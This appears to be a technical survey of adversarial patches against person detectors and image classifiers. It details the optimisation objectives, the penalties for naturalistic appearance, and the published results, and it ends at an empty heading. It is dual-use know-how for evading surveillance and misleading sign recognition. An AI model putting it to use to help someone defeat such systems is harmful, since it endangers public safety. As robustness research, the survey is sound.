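# Natural-looking adversarial patches made with generative models

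## Adversarial patches and why the early ones are easy to see

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image, printed or digital, whose colours someone has optimised to make a computer vision model fail. A person can hold one on a sheet of cardboard, wear it on a T-shirt or stick it to a road sign, and software processing the camera's images may then miss the person or misread the sign. Researchers have published such patches since about 2016. Most of the early ones are bright, busy rectangles that don't look like anything in particular and would probably make a passer-by stare. Naturalistic patches, which mostly came later, are designed to have the same effect while passing for an ordinary picture, logo or textile print. The main tool for making them is a generative model, a program that has learned to produce realistic images, which restricts the search for a patch to images of that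 kind.

### Patches and faint noise

An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model err. Patches are a later kind, and the earlier kind spreads noise over the whole picture, too weak for a person to see. The attacker looks for a change δ to an image x that makes the model's output for x + δ wrong while the size of δ stays below a small limit. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists the largest change to any one pixel and the straight-line distance between the two images among the usual measures of size. Nobody has settled why such weak noise can make a model err. One explanation, which Guesmi and colleagues take from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that a network multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, so thousands of small changes in the harmful direction add up to a large one. In their toy example,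 adding or subtracting 0.5 at every pixel raises the probability of a class from 12 to 82 per cent.

An attacker who wants to use faint noise normally needs to control the file that reaches the model, and someone who can only change objects in front of a camera has no such control. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network with changes that averaged 1.7 per pixel across the face, on a colour scale of 0 to 255. They found that printing and scanning a pattern shifts each pixel by 22.9 on average. Faint noise can still survive printing. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues recall that Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images in 2016, photographed them with a phone and still got a large fraction misclassified. But those attackers had made the whole picture, including the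 background. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues point out that an attacker working on a real object cannot change the background and must make the change strong enough for the camera to register.

An adversarial patch is allowed to be visible. It replaces the pixels in one small area with any colours, instead of adding to every pixel in the image. This freedom allows one patch to work whatever else is in the scene, which noise tailored to one photograph cannot do. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised such a patch over many images at once in *Adversarial Patch* and called it universal. An attacker can therefore print it without knowing where it will be placed.

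How much the attacker knows about the model matters too. In a white-box attack the attacker can see the model's structure and parameters and can compute exactly which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack the inside of the model is hidden. The attacker then has to query it and watch the outputs, or else make the patch on a different model and hope that it transfers. (Guesmi and colleagues file the transfer route under a separate name, grey-box; much of the patch literature does not.)

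### What a detector computes, and how to score an attack on it

An image classifier outputs one label for a whole picture. An object detector has the harder job of drawing a box around every object and labelling each box. Most work on naturalistic patches concerns detectors, usually ones that detect people.

YOLOv2, a common early target, is a detector that reduces the input image to a grid 32 times coarser and makes five predictions in each cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). Each prediction contains a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for every class, such as "person" or "car". *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) used YOLOv2 on images of 640 by 640 pixels, which give 400 cells and so 2,000 candidate boxes. Many of these boxes overlap on the same person, so a clean-up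 step keeps the highest-scoring box and discards its overlapping neighbours. Wu and colleagues argue that this step makes detectors hard to fool, because if a patch defeats one box, the next-best box takes its place. A patch therefore has to lower the score of every box that covers the person.

The usual measure of a detector is average precision (AP, or mAP when averaged over classes). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Raising the confidence threshold for counting a box tends to improve precision and lower recall. AP summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds in a score from 0 to 100, and a lower AP under attack means a stronger patch. Some studies instead report a success rate at one fixed threshold, which is easier to understand but depends on the choice of threshold.

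Neither number means much without a control patch, because covering any part of a person makes the person harder to detect. A control patch is a grey, random or otherwise unoptimised image of the same size and in the same place. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of control patches on COCO, a large set of labelled everyday photographs. They tried a grey patch and a crop from a Georges Seurat painting that happened to look like their best patch. R50-FPN in the table is a version of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies them.

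| Image placed on each person | AP, YOLOv2 | AP, YOLOv3 | AP, R50-FPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Random colours | 52.0 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Crop of the Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Patch optimised on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Patch optimised on R50-FPN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

On YOLOv2, a grey rectangle accounts for 15.6 of the 52.9 points that the best patch removes. For other objects, this control can do nearly as much harm as the patch. On a second photograph collection, Pascal VOC, Wu and colleagues found that grey rectangles reduced AP for aeroplanes from 77.5 to 3.0, and a patch they had optimised on people reduced it to 2.0. Comparing only 77.5 with 2.0 would therefore greatly overstate the patch's effect. The table also shows that patches transfer unevenly between detectors. The YOLOv2 patch harms R50-FPN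 slightly more than that detector's own patch does, while the R50-FPN patch is much weaker on YOLOv3.

### The standard objective

The usual way to make a patch against a person detector is to optimize it in a loop. A program runs the detector on a batch of photographs to find the people, then pastes the current patch on each person after randomly changing its size, angle and brightness. It runs the detector again on the altered photographs and computes how each pixel of the patch should change to lower the scores the detector still gives to people. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction and starts over with new photographs. The detector's parameters stay fixed throughout.

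In symbols, let P be the patch, I a photograph, θ a random transformation, and R(I, P, θ) the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in. Let sᵢ be the person score of candidate box i. The program looks for the patch that solves

minimise over P: E[ maxᵢ sᵢ(R(I, P, θ)) ] + γ · TV(P)

where E is the average over photographs and transformations, TV is a smoothness penalty and γ sets its weight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, use essentially this form. The maximum is there because of the clean-up step: as long as one box scores high, the detector still reports the person. Wu and colleagues get at the same thing differently, with a penalty on every box whose score is above −1, so that the patch spends no effort on boxes that are already harmless.

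How well a patch works depends on which detector score it is trained to minimise. Thys and colleagues tried three options against YOLOv2 and measured recall at a fixed working point, where clean images score 100 per cent because the detector's own output served as the reference. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87.14 per cent. Minimising the class score for "person" lowered it to 77.58 per cent, minimising the product of class score and objectness lowered it to 39.31, and minimising objectness alone gave the strongest result, 26.46. In one run that used the class score, the patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

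The average over random transformations goes by the name expectation over transformations. Its purpose is to stop the program from finding a pattern that works only at one exact angle and size. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise and varied brightness and contrast. Total variation, the TV in the formula, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

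TV(P) = Σ √( (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² )

Total variation is low for smooth images and high for speckled ones. Sharif and colleagues introduced it to patches because natural images change colour gradually and cameras blur sharp jumps between adjacent pixels. Wu and colleagues give a more practical reason. When the program shrinks a patch to fit a person in a photograph, it hardly uses some of the pixels, and without a penalty those pixels never receive a useful update.

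A third ingredient in many versions is the non-printability score, also from Sharif and colleagues. They printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours that the printer can reproduce. For each pixel, they multiplied together its distances to all 30, so the product is near zero whenever the pixel is close to any one of them. Thys and colleagues use the distance to the nearest printable colour instead. Xu and colleagues dropped the score because its weight is hard to set and it makes the optimisation rough. They instead fitted a model of how colours shift in print. All of these terms are still in use. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested patches inside three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. It found that transformations that respect the scene's geometry widen the range of views in which a patch works, while the two penalties mainly affect smoothness and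 printability.

### From eyeglass frames to clothing

The eyeglass frames made by Sharif and colleagues were an early success in the physical world. They covered about 6.5 per cent of a face image and cost around 22 cents to print. Three of the researchers wore them, and all three escaped recognition in at least 80 per cent of their photographs, though one needed larger frames to do so against one of the two networks. Impersonating a chosen person was less consistent, with success rates from 16 to 100 per cent depending on the wearer and the target. The researchers aimed from the start to make the attack inconspicuous, and glasses suited that aim because people already wear them.

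Brown and colleagues largely gave up trying to hide the attack. Their sticker, placed on a table beside a banana, changed a standard classifier's output from "banana" at 97 per cent confidence to "toaster" at 99. A photograph of a real toaster, used as a control, was far less effective at the same sizes. They also tried disguising the patch, for example as a tie-dye peace sign, and found that the disguised versions kept much of their effect. However, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that a disguised patch had to cover about 35 per cent of an image to succeed in roughly 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent for the plain patch.

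Karmon and colleagues instead made the patch smaller, a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, or about 2 per cent of the area, and kept it off the main object. They wanted to find classifiers' blind spots and had no interest in printing the patch. Their patches also worked on images that were not used in the optimisation.

Eykholt and colleagues took the work outdoors by sticking black and white strips on a stop sign. The strips were shaped to resemble graffiti, on the theory that people expect vandalism and ignore it. A classifier read the sign as a speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. However, the classifier worked on cropped images of signs. Wu and colleagues note that when Lu and colleagues tested such altered signs on detectors, including YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, the detectors still recognised them reliably.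 Fooling a detector required a follow-up attack that, in Thys and colleagues' description, filled the sign's whole red area with a pattern.

People are harder to work with than signs because they vary in build, pose and dress. Thys and colleagues nonetheless hid people from YOLOv2 with a patch about 40 centimetres wide. They measured the 26.46 per cent recall above by pasting the patch digitally into test photographs. They also filmed people holding a printed copy and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no figure. The patch had to sit near the middle of the body, and it did not transfer well to detectors of a different design, such as Faster R-CNN. When Xu and colleagues printed it on a T-shirt, it succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, because cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves. They filmed a person in a checkerboard shirt, tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame to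 learn how the fabric warps, and added those warps to the random transformations. Their shirt reached 57 per cent in the physical world and 74 per cent in digital tests. At about the same time, Wu and colleagues optimised patches against several detectors together and tested them on posters and clothes.

### Why the patterns come out garish

Very little in this objective depends on what a person sees. Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, describe conventional patches, which are optimised pixel by pixel, as chaotic, brightly coloured and closer to random noise than to real objects. A simplified case helps explain the saturated colours. If the detector's score were just a weighted sum of the patch's colour values, the lowest score would come from setting each value with a positive weight to zero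 and each value with a negative weight to its maximum. Every pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so every pixel would end up black, white or one of six pure colours. Neighbouring weights can have different signs, so neighbouring pixels could have very different colours. Real patches are less extreme than this because detectors are not linear, and smoothing and random resizing blur the outcome. But optimisation still pushes pixels towards extreme colours, since only the range of colours itself limits how far a pixel may move.

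In *LaVAN*, Karmon and colleagues optimised one set of patches with values allowed to exceed the range an image can hold, and another with values clipped to that range. On new images, the unrestricted patches displaced the original class every time, and the clipped ones did so in 78.9 per cent of cases. If an optimiser would gain from colours brighter than any screen can show, it will probably settle for the brightest available.

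Brown and colleagues' broader explanation is that a classifier has to pick out the most salient item in a picture, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubt this. They worked out which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label, and often found as much of the change outside the patch as inside it. In some images, almost none of the change was inside the patch.

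Some conventional patches contain recognisable things. Karmon and colleagues saw fur and eyes in theirs, and Wu and colleagues saw people and umbrellas. Yet the Seurat crop, which shares that look, beat plain grey by only 4.6 points on YOLOv2 and was slightly weaker than grey on R50-FPN. So most of a patch's effect comes from its fine detail rather than from the parts a person can name. A naturalistic patch might therefore show an ordinary subject and still carry the harmful detail.

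The smoothness penalty turns speckle into blobs, but a smooth blob is no closer to being a picture of something. Wu and colleagues optimised patches of 250 by 150 pixels, which have 112,500 separate colour values, and almost every way of setting those values looks like static. Ordinary pictures are a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and nothing in a pixel-by-pixel search keeps the patch among them.

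### Models that produce pictures

A generative model learns from a large collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. Restricting the search for a patch to images that the model tends to produce is called using a generative prior.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. Small changes to the latent vector usually change the image gradually, so a program can alter the whole picture by adjusting a few hundred numbers instead of more than a hundred thousand separate colour values.

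*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines a diffusion model as one that learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to images. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched the output of a pretrained GAN for images that lower a detector's score. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used diffusion models for the same purpose. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a fine-tuned ControlNet, an add-on that steers a diffusion model, to repaint vehicles in real photographs.

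## Natural, inconspicuous and imperceptible: what the words mean

A patch made with an image generator usually looks like a picture of something, but it may still look out of place, and people may still stare at it. Papers on naturalistic patches tend to treat looking natural, fitting the surroundings and avoiding attention as one achievement. Hu and colleagues, who printed generated dogs on T-shirts, call their patch "more natural looking and less conspicuous" than earlier ones and conclude that people will find it harder to identify, which is a guess that could be wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 whose papers stress that the attack looks natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 offered no experiment to support this. Eleven, including some of the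 same ones, relied on imitating a natural image, and Li and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether every natural image would work.

### Four properties

People use these words for at least four different properties, and testing each one means asking a viewer a different question.

A patch is natural if a person who sees it alone, cropped out of its surroundings, takes it for an ordinary picture, logo or texture. The origin of the image doesn't matter. The piece of a Seurat painting that Wu and colleagues used as a control is a real picture, but it resembles their optimised patch, so some viewers would probably reject both and others might accept both as art. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) has a similar criterion, "realistic", which requires that people mistake the patch for the scrawls and logos found on real objects. It also requires a patch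 to be "position irrelevant", so that it works wherever someone pastes it, because nobody can place a sticker by hand to the exact pixel, and "printable", so that it survives the printer's narrower range of colours. Wang and Wang argue that a patch needs all three to be inconspicuous in the physical world, but only realism concerns what a person sees. The other two determine whether the attack still works after printing and pasting, though position irrelevance can indirectly make a patch less conspicuous, since an attacker who can put a logo anywhere can choose a spot where people expect one.

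A patch fits its place if a person who looks straight at it finds nothing odd about a thing of that kind being there, so moving the patch can change whether it fits. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* includes fit in its definition of "stealthiness", which it equates with "perceptual realism" and explains as staying "visually coherent with the scene" and avoiding "salient or unnatural patterns that attract human attention". This definition combines three properties, but the main viewer study tested only one of them, by asking people which repainted vehicle best matched a reference area. In the car-park scenes of the aerial photographs, the reference was trees. From the air, a car painted to match them might pass for foliage, but someone parking next to it would see a car with a strange paint job. A second study asked about matching the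 environment and looking natural in a single question, so its answers cannot separate the two.

A patch is inconspicuous if it is unlikely to draw attention in the setting where people see it. This is harder to test than naturalness or fit, because asking someone about the patch draws their attention to it. A fair test would show people the scene without mentioning the patch, then record where they looked or what they remembered. Sharif and colleagues use a looser definition, in which people at the scene, or people watching the camera feed, "should not notice that an attack is taking place". People may still notice the glasses under this definition, as long as they don't suspect an attack.

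A change is imperceptible if a person cannot tell the altered scene from the original. Shown a picture of each and asked which is altered, they would be right about half the time. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the word "indistinguishable" because it stresses the comparison with a starting point. They distinguish it from "non-suspicious", which describes an input that only has to look real to a person and needs no original. They warn against measuring visibility by the size of the pixel changes. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it counts as a large change by that measure.

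Whether a patch is imperceptible also depends on which original it is compared with. Wang and Wang keep every pixel of their patch close to a real image, so a viewer may struggle to tell the two apart. But the patch is still plainly visible once someone pastes it onto a scene.

The question a paper asks viewers may not match its own definition of stealthiness. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) attack image classifiers with large patterns that imitate stains, snow or other textures. They define stealthiness as whether people can detect the change, but they asked viewers whether an image was "natural and realistic". Faint noise spread over the object and their own openly visible patterns got nearly the same score, 77 and 81 per cent. Viewers saw one image at a time with nothing to compare it with, so the question could not separate a change that people miss from one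 that they see and accept.

From here on, "natural" and "naturalistic" describe only how a patch looks by itself, and "inconspicuous" means that it doesn't draw attention where people see it. A naturalistic patch can therefore be conspicuous. This report uses "stealthy" only when describing studies that use the term, and its meaning there depends on what the researchers measured.

### Hard cases

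The table gives a reasonable reading of five cases. The viewer is a passer-by in an ordinary street, except for the blended patch, where the viewer is someone looking at the image that contains it.

| Case | Natural by itself | Fits its place | Inconspicuous | Imperceptible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog picture on a T-shirt | Yes | Yes | Depends on its size | No |
| Cartoon character on a car door | Yes | Seldom | Probably not | No |
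| Graffiti-like strips on a stop sign | Disputed | Where vandalism is common | Probably | No |
| Military camouflage on a lorry in a city | Yes | No | No | No |
| Patch blended into its background | As a scrap of texture | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the blending works |

People often wear pictures of animals on their shirts, so the dog is both natural and in place, but it is less clear whether it avoids attention. Hu and colleagues printed their patches 40 by 30 centimetres, and Wang and Wang object that such patches cover almost half of a T-shirt. A dog's face of that size may well draw more glances than an abstract print would. An advertising poster at a bus stop is a more extreme case, because it is an ordinary picture in its usual place but is meant to attract attention. Whether a patch looks in place also depends on the occasion, since the same shirt would look wrong at a funeral.

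The same cartoon character can fit one object and not another. Duan and colleagues put Pikachu, from the Pokémon cartoons, on a sports jersey as a fashion logo, where few people would think it strange. Li and colleagues tested a similar image on cars in a driving simulator. Replacing it with a cat raised the naturalness ratings by about 6 per cent, and replacing the bird used in another attack with the cat raised them by about 8 per cent. All of these are ordinary images, and Li and colleagues suspect that the relation between the picture and the vehicle matters. A further user study supported this. Still, a cat doesn't obviously fit a car better than a bird does. Some of the gain may come from how well each picture absorbs the optimised pattern, which would be a matter of naturalness rather than fit.

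Researchers disagree about the strips that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues call them visible but inconspicuous, and support this with a photograph of real graffiti on a sign. Duan and colleagues call the same strips "artificial graffiti" and present their own painted stains as more natural. Both could be right. Up close, the strips are too neat to pass for real vandalism, but a driver has no reason to check. So a patch can be inconspicuous without being natural. Whether it is inconspicuous also depends on its surroundings, since the strips would probably stand out on a road where every other sign is clean.

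Military camouflage is a familiar print, and a scrap of it would pass as natural anywhere. It can make a lorry hard to find in woodland, but the same lorry is one of the most noticeable things in a shopping street. A jacket in the same print fits the city well enough, because people wear camouflage as fashion. Camouflage that copies its surroundings closely is even more tied to one setting. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* notes that a moving vehicle would need repainting at every new background, so it also tries patterns based on something common to a whole type of scene, such as grass or water. Military camouflage is meant to hide the lorry from people, whereas a naturalistic patch is meant to hide its wearer only from the software.

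A blended patch is the only one of the five that can be imperceptible. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) start from the pixels already present at one spot in one image and alter them in ways that the eye is poor at noticing. If this works, the altered spot fits and draws no attention because the original spot was already unremarkable. Imperceptible means only that a person can't see the change, so an imperceptible change to a garish billboard would leave it as conspicuous as before. The patch is also tied to one background. If the same square is printed and stuck on a different wall, it becomes a visible square of unrelated texture. Dutta and Zhang observe that patches which mimic realistic images often remain noticeable, because a strong attack tends to need a large patch.

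### Who is looking, and for how long

A passer-by glances at a scene for a second or two and has no reason to search it. For this viewer, a patch mainly needs to be inconspicuous, and a natural look helps only so far as it keeps the glance short. Even a stare may not expose the attack. Brown and colleagues point out that people who notice a patch may not understand its purpose and may take it for art.

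A guard has more time and is paid to notice odd things. Sharif and colleagues mention that heavy make-up can defeat a bank's face-recognition cameras but may draw the attention of bystanders and then the police. Gilmer and colleagues sketch a site where cameras look for the faces of banned people, while guards make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. The intruder needs a disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. It doesn't have to resemble the intruder's own face, which the guards have never seen, so the changes need not be imperceptible. At a checkpoint where the guard compares each visitor with the photograph that the system has matched, glasses that fool only the software would fail, and Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker to prefer a good prosthetic mask. If a guard watches video with the detector's boxes drawn on it, a person without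 a box stands out, however ordinary the shirt.

Someone who inspects the object itself can take as long as they like and may have a clean copy to compare it with. They would notice almost any printed patch, because it has to be strong enough for a camera to register. At best, a natural appearance offers an innocent explanation. Sharif and colleagues call this plausible deniability and value it. A person who wants to avoid face recognition in shops, for example, could blame the system's failure on error or chance. They claim only that such attacks resist "at least cursory investigation".

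It also matters which object the viewer inspects. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera lens without changing anything in the scene. Its designers call it inconspicuous to the camera viewer. A person examining a road sign would find nothing wrong with the sign, but a technician cleaning the lens would presumably find the sticker at once.

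Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people can tell two images apart depends on how much time they have and how motivated they are to find a difference. Li and colleagues, who showed each picture for 2.5 seconds before asking for a rating, found that attacks looked more natural from farther away. One attack, called UPC, got better ratings overall than the attack by Duan and colleagues, but worse ones at 10 metres and at some viewing angles. A claim that a patch is inconspicuous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is looking, from how far away and for how long.

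Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without a person checking every input, and in that case none of the four properties matters to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues ask why anyone would bother with a subtle attack on a stop sign when they could cover the sign with a bag or push it over. They searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change and, as of 2018, found no convincing example. They do grant that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and may run longer before anyone detects it.

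## Similarity and style penalties on the pixels of a patch

An attacker can make a patch resemble a chosen picture or texture by penalising differences from it. The attack still adjusts the patch's pixels directly, as in a conventional patch attack, and needs no generative model. The methods differ mainly in how they measure resemblance and how strictly they enforce it.

### AdvCam and the Gram matrix

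AdvCam, the method that produced the stained stop signs of Duan and colleagues, attacks image classifiers. The attacker marks a region of a photograph and supplies a style image, such as a picture of rust or snow. The program then changes only the pixels in that region, in the direction that lowers

L = (L_style + L_content + L_smooth) + λ · L_adv

The style term relies on a second network, which can be any public image classifier and need not be the one under attack. Each layer of such a network applies many filters to an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. If F(i, k) is the response of channel i at position k, the layer's Gram matrix is

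G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) · F(j, k)

A diagonal entry of a Gram matrix measures how strongly one channel responds over the whole image, and an off-diagonal entry measures how much two channels respond in the same places. The style term adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the altered image and the style image over many layers.

A small example shows why this captures texture and ignores layout. Suppose a layer has only two channels and a two-by-two grid of positions. Channel A responds to brown and channel B to rough edges.

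| Image | Channel A | Channel B | G(A, A) | G(B, B) | G(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust stain on the left | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Same stain on the right, upside down | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Smooth brown on the left, rough edges on the right | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Moving the stain leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because each entry is a sum over all positions and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so the style distance between the top two images is zero. Separating the brown from the roughness changes G(A, B) from 5 to 0. That entry appears twice in the matrix, so the style distance is 5² + 5² = 50. Comparing the images position by position gives the opposite ranking, with the moved stain 30 away from the original and the smooth brown image only 20 away. A Gram matrix still captures some local arrangement, because each filter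 covers a small neighbourhood of pixels, and filters in deeper layers cover larger ones. Duan and colleagues use every convolutional layer, which captures both fine and coarse texture.

The content term compares the deeper-layer features of the altered and original photographs position by position. It keeps the two photographs close, so that a lamp covered in a new texture still looks like a lamp. The attacker can leave it out when the region is blank. A distance between a network's features, rather than between raw pixels, is called a perceptual distance. The smoothness term is the total variation penalty. When the attacker targets a particular false label, the adversarial term is log p(true label) − log p(false label), which falls as the classifier's probability shifts from the true label to the false one. At each step, AdvCam places the image on a randomly chosen background and uses the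 rotation, size and colour shift that hurt the attack most, instead of the usual averaging over random transformations.

The weight λ sets the balance between camouflage and attack. Duan and colleagues start at 1,000 and raise λ in steps of 1,000, up to 10,000, until the classifier gives the wrong answer, so each image gets roughly the smallest weight that works. On 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection for training classifiers, a larger λ raised the success rate by up to 20 per cent. Enlarging the region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels had a greater effect, raising it by up to 40 per cent.

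In a smaller test with 150 photographs, AdvCam found a working example for 122 of them and a conventional patch for 101. This comparison favours AdvCam, which could alter the whole region of the object, while the patch was limited to a circle inside it. The classifier under attack was a separately trained copy of the one that the attacker could see, which makes transfer fairly easy. The people who later judged how natural the images looked saw only the successes. Duan and colleagues also printed some patterns, including tree bark that was classified as a street sign, but they show only examples and give no success rate. Some of their digital examples alter the object's surroundings instead of the object. In one, changing a price tag caused a revolver to be classified as toilet tissue.

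Wei, Yu and colleagues, in *Aesthetic Yet Customizable Adversarial Patches Towards Physical Attacks*, apply the same style and content terms to patches against YOLOv2. They train a network that turns any cartoon into a patch in a single pass, keeping the cartoon's subject and adding the style of a chosen artwork. Their patches hid people from the detector, while an unaltered cartoon did not. Styles with richer and more saturated colours made more effective patches, but styles also differ in texture, so this doesn't prove that colour was responsible.

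Tan and colleagues took a different approach in 2021 with legitimate adversarial patches (LAP). According to Wei and colleagues, LAP uses colours, edges and texture to judge whether a patch looks reasonable, and they criticise it for leaving out style. The survey by Guesmi and colleagues describes LAP as training in two stages, the second of which turns an initial patch into the final one. LAP also rescales the patch together with the photograph, because detectors resize their input to a square, which can weaken a patch.

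### Staying close to one picture

A style penalty based on Gram matrices works for textures such as stains, bark and snow, where the layout hardly matters. A patch that shows a recognisable subject, such as a dog's face, has to match a picture position by position.

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) keeps its patterns within a fixed distance ε of a chosen natural image. After every update, the method, called UPC, moves any pixel that differs from the natural image by more than ε back to that limit. UPC first makes the detector, Faster R-CNN, propose fewer and worse boxes, then attacks the labels and positions of the boxes that remain. The patterns go on several parts of a person's clothing at once, and the random transformations include stretching and bending.

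They tested UPC in 20 virtual scenes, each with 18 cameras and three levels of light, and counted how often the detector still labelled the figure a person. The detector recognised a standing figure in 98 per cent of images without any pattern and 96 per cent with ordinary pictures on the clothing. With UPC patterns, the rate fell to 39 per cent when they covered three regions and 7 per cent when they covered eight. The attack was weaker on a sitting figure, which the detector recognised in 46 per cent of images, because the pose hides some of the patterns. When real volunteers walked towards a camera, the detector found the person in 865 of 3,693 video frames, or 23 per cent. With a similar pattern on two real cars, it labelled about a quarter of the photographs correctly. The patterns transferred less well to detectors of other designs, and YOLOv3 still found the walking figure in 69 per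 cent of the virtual images.

These are strong results, but they can't be compared directly with results for a single patch on the chest, because the eight patterned regions make up most of an outfit.

Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, replace the fixed limit with a penalty. The attacker picks an artwork N, and the program minimises

L = L_det + 8 · L_sim² + 0.5 · TV(P)

where L_det is the highest person score in each photograph, averaged over photographs, and L_sim measures how far the patch P is from N. They tried two versions of L_sim. One is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. The other is the negative cosine similarity, −(P · N) / (|P| |N|), which treats the two images as long lists of numbers and compares their directions. A uniformly darker copy of the artwork has the same direction, so the cosine version leaves the patch free to change its overall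 brightness.

As published, the cosine version of the penalty would push the patch away from the artwork. Pixel values are never negative, so L_sim lies between −1 and 0, and its square is smallest when the patch and the artwork are least similar. The patches in the paper do resemble their artworks, so the program presumably computed something else, such as the square of one minus the similarity.

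The table gives mAP on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, where the detector's own output on the clean photographs counts as 100. On YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, the cosine version lowered mAP to 8.81 and the squared-difference version lowered it to 14. The cosine patch was also closer to the artwork, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.95 against 0.88. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

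| Detector | Thys and colleagues (conventional) | Hu and colleagues (GAN) | AdvART | UPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 20.8 | 48.62 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 15.82 | 54.40 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 10.02 | 34.93 | 63.82 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 17.7 | 64.21 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25 | 8.67 | 8.81 | 57.93 |

AdvART is stronger than the GAN patch on two of the five detectors and weaker on the rest. Guesmi and colleagues say the GAN patches had an advantage because they were trained and tested without random transformations. When the team trained both with transformations, AdvART held up better. The YOLOv3 row looks odd because AdvART also beats the conventional patch there. A penalty only restricts the choice of patch, so a well-optimised patch without one should be at least as strong under the same conditions. Either the conditions differed or the conventional patch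 was not the best available. UPC does badly throughout, probably in part because Huang and colleagues designed it for Faster R-CNN and for several regions of clothing.

The result also depends on the artwork, and four others gave mAP between 9.85 and 15.14 on YOLOv4-tiny. When one person wore the patch on a T-shirt, the detector missed them 72 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for the GAN patch. The tests have no control with the unaltered artwork, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from covering the person.

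The visually realistic patch of Wang and Wang, which attacks classifiers, returns to a fixed limit, starting from a real image and keeping every pixel within ε of it. To make the patch work anywhere, the method searches near the current position for the place where the patch is least effective and improves it there. To prepare the patch for printing, the method searches for the values of λ and γ at which the colour distortion λ · Pᵞ weakens the patch most, and optimises the patch under that distortion.

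On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a patch of relative size 0.3 with ε = 16, on a colour scale of 0 to 255, fooled each of four classifiers more than 90 per cent of the time, and one of them, VGG-16, every time. As a control, Wang and Wang count a success only if the unaltered picture in the same place leaves the label correct. When they tried every fifth position in 100 photographs, the patch worked in nearly all positions on VGG-16 and in about 80 per cent on the other three.

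There is much less evidence from print. Three objects, a water bottle, a toilet roll and a computer mouse, were photographed with the original picture and then with the patch, and only the patch fooled the classifier. Sharif and colleagues measured an average shift of 22.9 per pixel from printing and scanning, more than the 16 by which each pixel of this patch may change. A uniform shift over the patch might do little harm, and the colour distortion step prepares the patch for such shifts, but three objects are too few to show that it generally works.

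### Making the patch less visible

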